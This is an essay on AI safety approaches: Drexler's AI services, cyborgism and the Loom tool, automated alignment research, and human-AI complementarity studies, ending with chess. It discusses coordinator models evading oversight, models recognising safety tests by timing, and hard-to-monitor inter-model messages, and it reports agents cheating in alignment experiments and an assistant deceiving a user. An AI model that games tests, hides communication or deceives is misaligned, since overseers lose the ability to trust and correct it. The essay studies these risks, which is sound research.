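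Shah thought there was still an important difference, because the dangerous aims would be in a plan that people could inspect, whereas an integrated agent might hide its plans and resist changes to its goals. But Wei Dai was imagining a hurried builder who had changed the planner to write for machines instead of people. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, suggested that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software. That is sensible advice, but it won't stop a careless developer.

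Ngo was more worried about the service that coordinates the others. It would need broad knowledge of the world to handle unfamiliar tasks, and it might have to follow complex plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

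Drexler left this problem open. He wrote that there is no clear line between agents and other systems, and that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He called for more research on how to prevent that. His safety argument is therefore much stronger for a single translation than for a network of services that runs for months.

### Misuse and nominal approval

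Drexler expected criminals and other bad actors to use AI services, and companies to use them to make products more addictive. He also expected that advanced services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and that someone would eventually build one unless others prevented it. He hoped defenders would already have equally advanced services for detecting and containing such an agent.

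Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time to prepare, since people who can assemble an agent from services may do so almost as soon as the services exist. Drexler's report said that building a general agent was widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs, which would have left defenders some time. Companies turned language models into agents so easily that it is now harder to believe such breakthroughs were needed.

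Human approval could also become a formality. Drexler thought AI would take over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, while leaders kept the slower strategic ones. He argued that an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader several excellent options, so leaders should lose little by making the final choice themselves. If time was short, a leader could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice". That would preserve the leader's authority but add very little human judgment.

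Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it. The company would have little reason to keep the executive, and might become one combined system with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler still expected senior leaders to keep their authority, because the risks of giving it up would grow while the benefits shrank. That expectation is more plausible for heads of government than for middle managers, whose employers can remove them from the process.

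### The forecast and the systems of 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the forecast has held up well. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credited Drexler with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

Many current systems have this structure. By 2026, companies were running teams of AI models that call on tools and on each other. In his June 2025 AI Prospects essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler described two early examples from research. Biomni, from a group at Stanford, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses several agents to develop training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek is a small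 version of the AI research service Drexler had predicted.

The forecast was wrong to expect that the services would be built from narrow systems. Drexler had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because training would remove abilities the system didn't need. Alexander took this to mean that nobody could ask a service that runs election campaigns to design a rocket. Today's language models can work on both tasks, as well as translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler admits in his 2025 essay that he had no idea how strong and general these models could become.

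This weakens some of the safety mechanisms. A developer can now create a service by telling a general model to do one job, but the model keeps all its other abilities. A model told to criticise vaccine plans may also be able to write them, operate laboratory software and compose persuasive emails. If the proposers and critics are copies of one model, they are more likely to share blind spots. Withholding information still helps, because a copy that never receives a confidential file can't leak it. But a general model has already learned a great deal in training, so developers have much less to withhold.

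Drexler was also too quick to conclude that general agents would offer little of value. By 2023 he accepted that language models had made such agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. But he still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of specialised ones. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he has underexplored.

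His 2025 essay argues that general models dominate because AI companies found it easier to spend more money on one model than to build many specialised ones. Training costs rise roughly with the square of a model's size, so the computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could instead produce 100 models with 50 billion each, or ten times as many parameters in total. But someone has to choose the smaller models' specialities, collect the right data and check their answers, and the people who know enough about heart disease or materials science rarely know how to train AI. Drexler expects this to change as AI helps experts build their own models and takes over coordinating them.

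In that arrangement, large general models would specialise in coordination, much like the overseer Ngo worried about. Drexler acknowledges that a coordinator could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities of its own. He suggests filtering what it learns in training and giving it only selective access to outside services. People could also monitor the messages between models, but he expects models to replace text with lists of numbers that carry meaning more directly. Those messages would be much harder for people to read, which would weaken one of the main reasons for dividing the work.

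Another way to avoid a powerful AI coordinator is to have a person do the coordinating, which is the idea behind cyborgism.

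## Keeping a person steering the model at every step

Cyborgism is a proposal that a person steer a language model closely and supply all the direction, so that the model need not act as an agent. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus presented it in *Cyborgism* (2023) as a way to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would take over more and more of this research while people mostly checked the results. Dupuis and janus wanted to speed up the research without handing it over to the models.

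### The case against an automated research assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Companies turn a base model into a chat model with further training, often using people's ratings of its answers.

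Dupuis and janus thought base models lacked four things that an autonomous research assistant would need. They thought supplying them would be dangerous, because a powerful agent would need the same four to take control from humanity. They made the same objection to oracles, the question-answering systems that Armstrong preferred, since a good oracle also has to pursue an answer, keep track of a long argument and avoid mistakes.

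They also thought building such assistants would be counterproductive. A half-finished assistant would be useful only for narrow tasks, and by the time it could transform research, a dangerous agent would be close. The extra training would also narrow what the model could write. Chat models tend to give much the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. Dupuis and janus preferred to leave the gaps alone and make use of them.

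| What a base model lacks | Why an assistant needs it | What the gap offers a person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | To keep working towards a result | The model will continue any line of thought, and a small edit can change its course |
| A long thread | To finish a long project | It starts afresh whenever the person replaces the text |
| A fixed place in the real world | To know the date, the project and who is asking | It can write as many different characters and reason from false assumptions |
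| Reliability | To work unchecked | Its rare best outputs can be original, even if most are poor |

The person fills all four gaps by choosing the goal, keeping track of the work so far, knowing the real situation and discarding the mistakes. Since 2023, companies have trained agents that run experiments for days, so one researcher's refusal to build such agents now delays them less than it might have then.

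### A session in Loom

The main tool for this is Loom, an interface that janus built for writing with a base model. It displays the text as a tree. The user can generate several continuations from any point, follow one of them, edit it, and go back to an earlier fork.

Suppose a researcher wants to find ways a safety test could give false reassurance. The example is invented, but its steps and settings follow *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to cyborgism connected with the AI Safety Camp research programme. Base models respond poorly to short questions, so she writes the opening of a document in which an answer would naturally appear. She chooses a conversation between two engineers whose model passed every test but misbehaved a month later.

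She asks for eight one-paragraph continuations and sets the temperature, which controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens, to about 1. Low temperatures tend to produce repetition, and users found that values above 1.5 usually produced gibberish. Most of the eight are dull. In one, an engineer remarks that the tests always ran at night, when the servers responded faster, so the model could have recognised a test by its timing. The researcher follows that branch. She deletes an off-topic sentence, types "The other thing nobody checked was" and generates again.

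A few forks later, she asks for only two continuations at a time to keep the discussion coherent. When the discussion goes stale, she returns to an earlier fork or raises the temperature. Finally, she takes the timing idea to a chat model, which is usually better at logic and facts, and checks her laboratory's records for the timing difference.

Generating many continuations makes a model's unreliability much less of a problem. If one continuation in ten is good, eight attempts will include at least one good continuation 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and 30 attempts will do so 96% of the time. Janus generated from fewer than five to about 100 continuations at each fork, and usually chose again within a paragraph. The largest resulting tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

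A person can also steer a model by choosing among its continuations. Twenty choices among eight continuations pick out one of 8²⁰ possible sequences, or roughly a billion billion, and janus found that selection alone could take a text almost anywhere. But the person has to recognise a good continuation. *The Compleat Cybornaut* warns that the less a user knows about a subject, the harder it is to write a useful opening and spot invented facts. Engelbart's architect had an easier job because his computer calculated the glare from a window, whereas a language model might invent it.

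### How the plan could fail

Dupuis and janus admitted that cyborgism might not help much. One commenter cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If reading and choosing take 60% of a researcher's time, even an instantaneous model makes the work only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%, and expected agents to do better because they don't wait for a person.

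This approach could also speed up dangerous capabilities. The post compares this to making a missile more accurate. Better fins help up to a point. A computer that steers the missile towards its target helps much more, but it also moves some of the goal-seeking into the machine. Similarly, a record of every branch a researcher chose would be good data for training a model to choose without the researcher. Dupuis and janus warned against this temptation, yet their speculative long-term plan included training models on data from people's sessions, to bring the models more "in sync" with their users. It is hard to see how developers could do that without also making it easier to train models to choose without people.

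They worried most that other AI researchers would adopt the same tools. They considered avoiding public demonstrations and restricting access, but noted that these measures would probably be least effective for the most useful tools.

They also warned that people might build systems in which the human no longer provides the direction. They defined a cyborg as a system in which "the human is the only one steering", but conceded that nobody could say precisely what that meant. In the comments, the AI researcher David Krueger called this the most fundamental objection, because nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis agreed that the question was important, but said the whole point, unlike in delegation, was to work out how to keep people fully in control.

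Other commenters disagreed about what losing control would look like. One pictured a range from the person being in charge to the machine being in charge. Another expected the two together to pursue a goal that neither had started with. That commenter still thought the problem easier than aligning an autonomous AI, because a misaligned cyborg that contains no AI agent could not rapidly improve itself. A third agreed that the person does much of the steering, but not always, because the model also shapes the text between the person's choices.

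Janus's account of how Loom came about supports the third commenter. In 2020 janus was using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, through a text-adventure game. A character in one of the stories described a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together, and janus steered the story towards finding out more. One branch of the story produced an operating manual that included principles for the interface. Janus had already wanted software that could branch, and had selected the passages that led to the manual, but had not expected a manual and felt that far more had come out of the process than janus had put in. Janus approved and rejected passages, while the model supplied much of the content.

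Long sessions can also affect the person's judgment. A commenter who had worked in a similar way described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned about lost sleep and spirals of negative thinking. Janus had lost that boundary too, but found that seeing several continuations side by side made each one feel more arbitrary and less upsetting.

### Pantheon and the evidence of benefit

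*Pantheon Interface* (2024) describes a later tool from the cyborgism project that reverses the roles in Loom. The person types a stream of thoughts, and AI characters called daemons interrupt with questions and comments. Each daemon reads what the person has written, drafts a long list of possible responses and narrows it down to one. The person does the thinking and can ignore the daemons, so it is much clearer than in Loom that the person is steering.

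Pantheon also moved away from base models. Its developers had written base-model characters with interesting personalities, but these collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" when given a real user's text. The developers therefore ran the daemons on a chat model and used the base model only to predict the user's next thought. The chat model introduced mode collapse, so they favoured surprising responses. One user complained that the daemons had discarded better questions for being too obvious, and a developer had noticed this too.

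There is little evidence that any of this improves research. Pantheon's developers reported that it helped them with blank pages and with keeping up momentum, which is useful but is little evidence of the quality of their ideas. Janus, who had used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months, wrote that it had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The benefits janus claimed were indirect, such as understanding in 2020 why models do better when they write out their reasoning, about two years before this became widely known. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* recounts an attempt to answer a philosophical essay with the help of a base model and two chat models, which were hard to prompt into useful criticism of the human's approach. None of these accounts compares researchers who used the tools with similar researchers who did not.

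### Handing the research to AI

Supporters of the rival plan want AI agents to do the research and each generation to help align the next. This plan has produced much better data.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a test from April on the problem of supervising a model that is more capable than its supervisor. A weak model trains a stronger one, and the score is the share of the gap between them that the training recovers:

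gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a trained model that scores 70 has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and ran their own experiments, then recovered 0.97 in five more days. The copies worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

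The best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had partly exploited peculiarities of the small models. They also cheated, and one bypassed the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

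In this study, agents did much better when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point than when they all started alike, but prescribing a workflow hurt their performance.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described a larger study in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests that hide a harmful purpose. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks, measuring how much of the distance to a perfect result it closed on each one. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half the distance. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction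 is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving two benchmarks and ignoring a third.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but the check used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of about ten percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

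For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so, and each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

The comparison favored the agents, which could revise their ideas after every result, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which is unsurprising for first drafts. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only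 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

Their other experiment is more informative about human direction. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. A vague nudge had helped in April by stopping the agents from all trying the same thing, but an expert's specific idea added no measurable benefit in this experiment.

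The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score. No confirmed cheat became a reported result. In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, near the released model's 72%. That score came from the same automated audit whose results the agent was trying to improve, and the researchers did not check whether the gain would last through further training on other tasks.

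### Research without a reliable score

In both studies, people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The agents were then very good at improving the scores. That is a different task from deciding whether a lower deception score means that a far more capable model is safe.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Agents trained on such judgments tend to make errors that reviewers miss, such as harmful plans that score well, even if no agent is sabotaging anything.

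Combining the evidence is fuzzy too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of hiding a dangerous aim, and that such a model would pass any one safety test 10% of the time, while a safe model always passes. If a model passes three independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if the tests share a weakness, so that a model that fools one fools all three, the chance is still about 9%. Wrongly treating the tests as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 90, even if every individual result were correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make shared weaknesses more common, for the same reason that copies of one model would make poor critics in Drexler's scheme.

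Scientists in other fields correct bad judgments through repeated experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It argues that much of the field is ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging, and that automating this part would help with the conceptual part. Anthropic suggests one way this could happen is by using better methods of weak supervision to train agents on fuzzier tasks. But *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after work that took up much of 2025.

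Having a person steer the model at every step does not avoid the problem either, because the person's judgment fails on these tasks. Steering does let the person see how an argument developed and notice early when something looks odd, which is harder with a finished paper that has 1,600 experiments behind it. Whether researchers would catch more errors this way is an open question. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods, but they did not test whether the refining improves the result.

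## Testing whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

An experiment can show whether a person improves on an AI's work if it compares the two together with the AI alone. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Many studies check only whether people do better with AI than without it, which is a much easier test to pass.

People working with an AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were 55% accurate on their own and 69% accurate when they saw an AI's prediction, but the AI alone was 73% accurate. A website that cared only about accuracy should have used the AI without human judges.

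### Three scores on the same items

The test needs items with known answers, such as old cases whose outcomes are now clear. One group of people answers them unaided, the AI answers them alone, and a second group answers them with the AI's help. With two groups, nobody sees an item twice, and assigning people at random keeps the most skilled from ending up in one group. The participants should resemble the people who would do the real job, because a result from paid volunteers may not hold for specialists.

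The gains are usually small, so the test also needs a lot of items. If the pair and the AI alone differ on 10% of items, with only one of them right, the test needs about 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points. An agreement rate like the one Nolla reports for its acne prescriptions is easier to collect but can't replace the three scores, because it also counts cases in which the clinician and the system agreed but were both wrong.

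### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) scored people and AI on tasks that resemble checking an AI's work. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online, covering 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether an AI's last message was deceptive and whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three people answered each item in each version of the test, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

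Per 1,000 items, the results without any AI help for the people were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

Shi and colleagues call the 127 items that only the people got right the opportunity, because a human answer would correct the AI there. They call the 155 that only the AI got right the risk, because a human answer would replace a correct one. A perfect chooser, who always picks a right answer if either side has one, would score:

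ceiling = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The most that choosing can add follows from three sums:

AI accuracy = both right + risk

human accuracy = both right + opportunity

ceiling = both right + risk + opportunity

Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the ceiling leaves the opportunity, and subtracting the people's accuracy leaves the risk. The comparison that matters is with whichever side is more accurate, and subtracting the larger number leaves the smaller remainder:

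maximum gain over the better side = the smaller of opportunity and risk

Here the opportunity is 12.7 percentage points, which is a lot. But it can never exceed the AI's error rate, so if an AI is right 98% of the time, the best possible partner can add only two points.

The gain also depends on how often people and the AI get the same items wrong. If their errors in this study had been independent, people would have been right on 217 (62.5%) of the 347 items that the AI got wrong. They were right on only 127, because people and AI tend to find the same items hard. The errors of two AI models overlap even more. On the items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, someone who always picked the better answer from Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%. Picking the better answer from one of these models and a panel of people would score 78.1% to 79.1%. The people were less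 accurate than Sonnet, but they corrected more of its errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

This ceiling applies only to choosing between two finished answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair can also reach an answer that neither gave at first. If the true cost of something is $100, and a person estimates $90 and an AI estimates $112, their average of $101 is closer than either estimate. On harder questions, discussion might also lead to a better answer than either side's first one, though it can also spread one side's mistake to the other.

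### What AI help did to the human answers

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, but didn't show how confident it was. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and answered those it was confident about, and people could edit its answers and answer the remaining parts.

Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's partial answers. However, on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. People did better with help on the items the models got right, which offset these losses in the overall average.

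Converting the Sonnet figures to 1,000 items shows what happened to the opportunity:

| | People without help | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the AI right | 155 | 107 |
| Only the people right | 127 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Ceiling for a perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% |

People with suggestions made 56 fewer useful corrections per 1,000 items, a 44% drop. Human accuracy barely changed, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the drop.

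In one example, an assistant told a user which statement fitted "my demographic trend" for eating disorders, and its answer assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three people who judged this without help correctly called it deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions strongly favored the wrong answer but included the right one, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong one. Across the deception dataset, when Sonnet's favored answer was wrong and another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

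These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each version as a separate study in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned to get help. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the results can't show which kind is better. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when helping people, which may explain part of a 26-point fall in human accuracy on one of the datasets.

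In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers on questions where the model was unsure. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Both studies found that suggestions mainly help when the AI is right, but only the later one found that they make people do worse when it is wrong, and that finding needs a randomized test.

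Small choices in handling the data can also reverse a result. Shi and colleagues found that, on one dataset, leftover answers from an earlier round gave the people without help about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the others. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the help looked harmful. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because of how those answers were typed, and almost none from people using Gemini's more structured form. That made the help look better than it was. They corrected both problems, but a company running its own test could easily miss them.

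### Knowing which answer to take

People can also answer unaided and leave a program to choose between their answer and the AI's. If the program starts with the AI's answer and sometimes switches to the human one, then:

accuracy = AI accuracy + share of items where switching corrects an error − share where it introduces one

In the first table, there are 282 items on which exactly one side is right, and the AI is right on 155 of them, or 55%. A chooser must therefore pick the right answer on more than 55% of those items to beat the AI alone. Tossing a coin would give an overall score of 63.9% on average, halfway between the two sides' scores.

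The usual method is to switch to the person when the AI seems unsure. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the two, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better side alone. Some combinations did help. When Sonnet was paired with a panel of people working without help, taking the answer from whichever side's votes agreed more closely raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. The highest possible accuracy for that pairing was 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

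The AI's stated confidence was too weak a guide to when people should answer instead. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With Gemini, one rule based on a confidence cutoff sent only 54 of 3,163 questions to people and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections. The worst cases were confident mistakes. For 39 unsafe instructions to the household robot, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so the program had no signal to switch to the human answer.

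The researchers also tried assigning questions by subject. They gave a language model a list of the kinds of question on which people had done better in Xu and colleagues' study and asked it to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each new item. This method scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns from one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

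Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's is harder when one side is much stronger. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 68.9% of items and the people on 49.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9%, so only the AI was right on about 28%. The best rule for choosing gained 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with human ratings gave better results than either alone, and people trusted the AI more appropriately when it showed them evidence without its verdict.

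If people can veto the AI's decisions, nobody has to know which of them is right. On one group of household-robot tasks, requiring both a person and Sonnet to agree before the robot acted would prevent 48 unsafe actions that Sonnet alone would have allowed, but add 15 needless refusals. With Gemini, the figures would be 20 and 14. This is a good trade if harm is much worse than delay. But unsafe instructions are probably rarer in real homes than in the test, so needless refusals would matter more there. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that people may be worth including when they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. A useful test should therefore report which errors each side made as well as how many.

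### What many experiments found together

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each one as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. Compared with the better of the two alone, the pairs did worse:

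| Experiments | Pair compared with the better side alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final decision.

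Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. The researchers who tested fake hotel reviews used the same design to test bird identification, again with an AI that was 73% accurate. People alone scored 81% on birds, and the pair scored 90%. If the errors were independent, someone who always picked correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would have scored about 95% on birds and 88% on hotel reviews. The pair could probably have beaten its better member on both tasks, but it did so only on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Who makes the final decision may matter too. People made it in over 95% of the systems, so they could overrule the AI even when it was better at the task.

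Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

A large analysis of generative AI studies does not support the idea that pairs are improving. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. A smaller analysis by the same three researchers, which included almost none of these papers, had given some reason to think pairs were improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no clear gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

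The second figure is less certain. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, and leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. It also checked the averages, spreads and sample sizes from 30 papers and found no errors. That is encouraging, but different models can make the same mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent checks.

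This time, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is consistent with the argument for dividing work among specialists, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results also varied widely. When pairs were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a reason to expect no gain by default, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular team will achieve one.

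### Chess, where the human contribution faded

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov describes the idea of partnering with a machine to produce "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Some of the world's top players tried this in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002.

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments, in which people could use any computer help they liked. A team called ZackS won the first, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. It had no titled players, yet it finished ahead of Hydra, the sponsor's powerful chess machine. Hydra entered twice, once alone and once with people able to intervene, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reports that both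 versions went out early. Having a person on the team was evidently not enough to win. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won the sixth event in 2007 with his wife Iweta, an international master. A 32-processor computer came sixth, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

Even in those years, the human advantage was hard to measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the freestyle games with games between computers alone, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that program's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The two sets of games used different time limits, so neither measure establishes whether the human partners helped.

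Correspondence chess gives a longer record. Players have days to consider a move, and the international federation lets them use chess programs. By the 28th world championship, 87% of the games in the final were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). The winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, won four games and drew 12. He said success came from having the time and patience to feed the computer more good ideas than the opponent did.

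Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship in 2022 with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he denied that the best computer had simply prevailed, and said that the new moves and long-term plans were human ideas that computers had checked. In a 2017 game, for instance, he played a move that seemed to lose a piece, and its strength became clear only several moves later.

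Edwards was much gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Programs based on neural networks had transformed the game within about two years, and strong events regularly ended with every game drawn. Edwards thought that people's main remaining hope was slow maneuvering in blocked positions. In one game from the championship final, this approach took 37 moves to force a single pawn forward. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for an opponent to claim a draw. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one follower of the next championship joked that the only win might come from someone miscopying the computer's move. Followers had counted 55 draws by November 2023.

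So many draws suggest that human ideas rarely decide games any more. They do not prove that people add nothing, since two perfect players might also draw every game. A direct test would match the teams against the same programs running alone on equal hardware. People could still visibly contribute for about 20 years after machines had overtaken them, counting from Deep Blue's victory to Edwards's 2017 game.

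### When the advantage should last

Chess is unusually unfavorable to the human partner because the program has complete information about the board and the rules define winning. People should remain useful for longer in tasks where they make different mistakes from the AI, where someone can tell which of the two to trust, and above all where they have information the AI lacks.

People and AI make different mistakes because they have different experience. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation and everyday fraud in AI conversations, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. In Shi and colleagues' deception dataset, Sonnet wrongly accused an AI trader of deception in 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake only twice. These differences may shrink when both learn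 from the same material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and AI judgments in science can be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

If a rule reliably predicts when an AI will be wrong, its developers can use that rule to find what to fix, and the advantage of adding people can disappear. In a dataset of questions about different cultures, people and Sonnet marked each of several answers true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse was true on 23. Switching to the human answer in those cases would have added 73 correct answers out of 1,227, or about six percentage points. But nearly all the questions had only one true answer, so telling Sonnet to pick one might have worked as well without any people.

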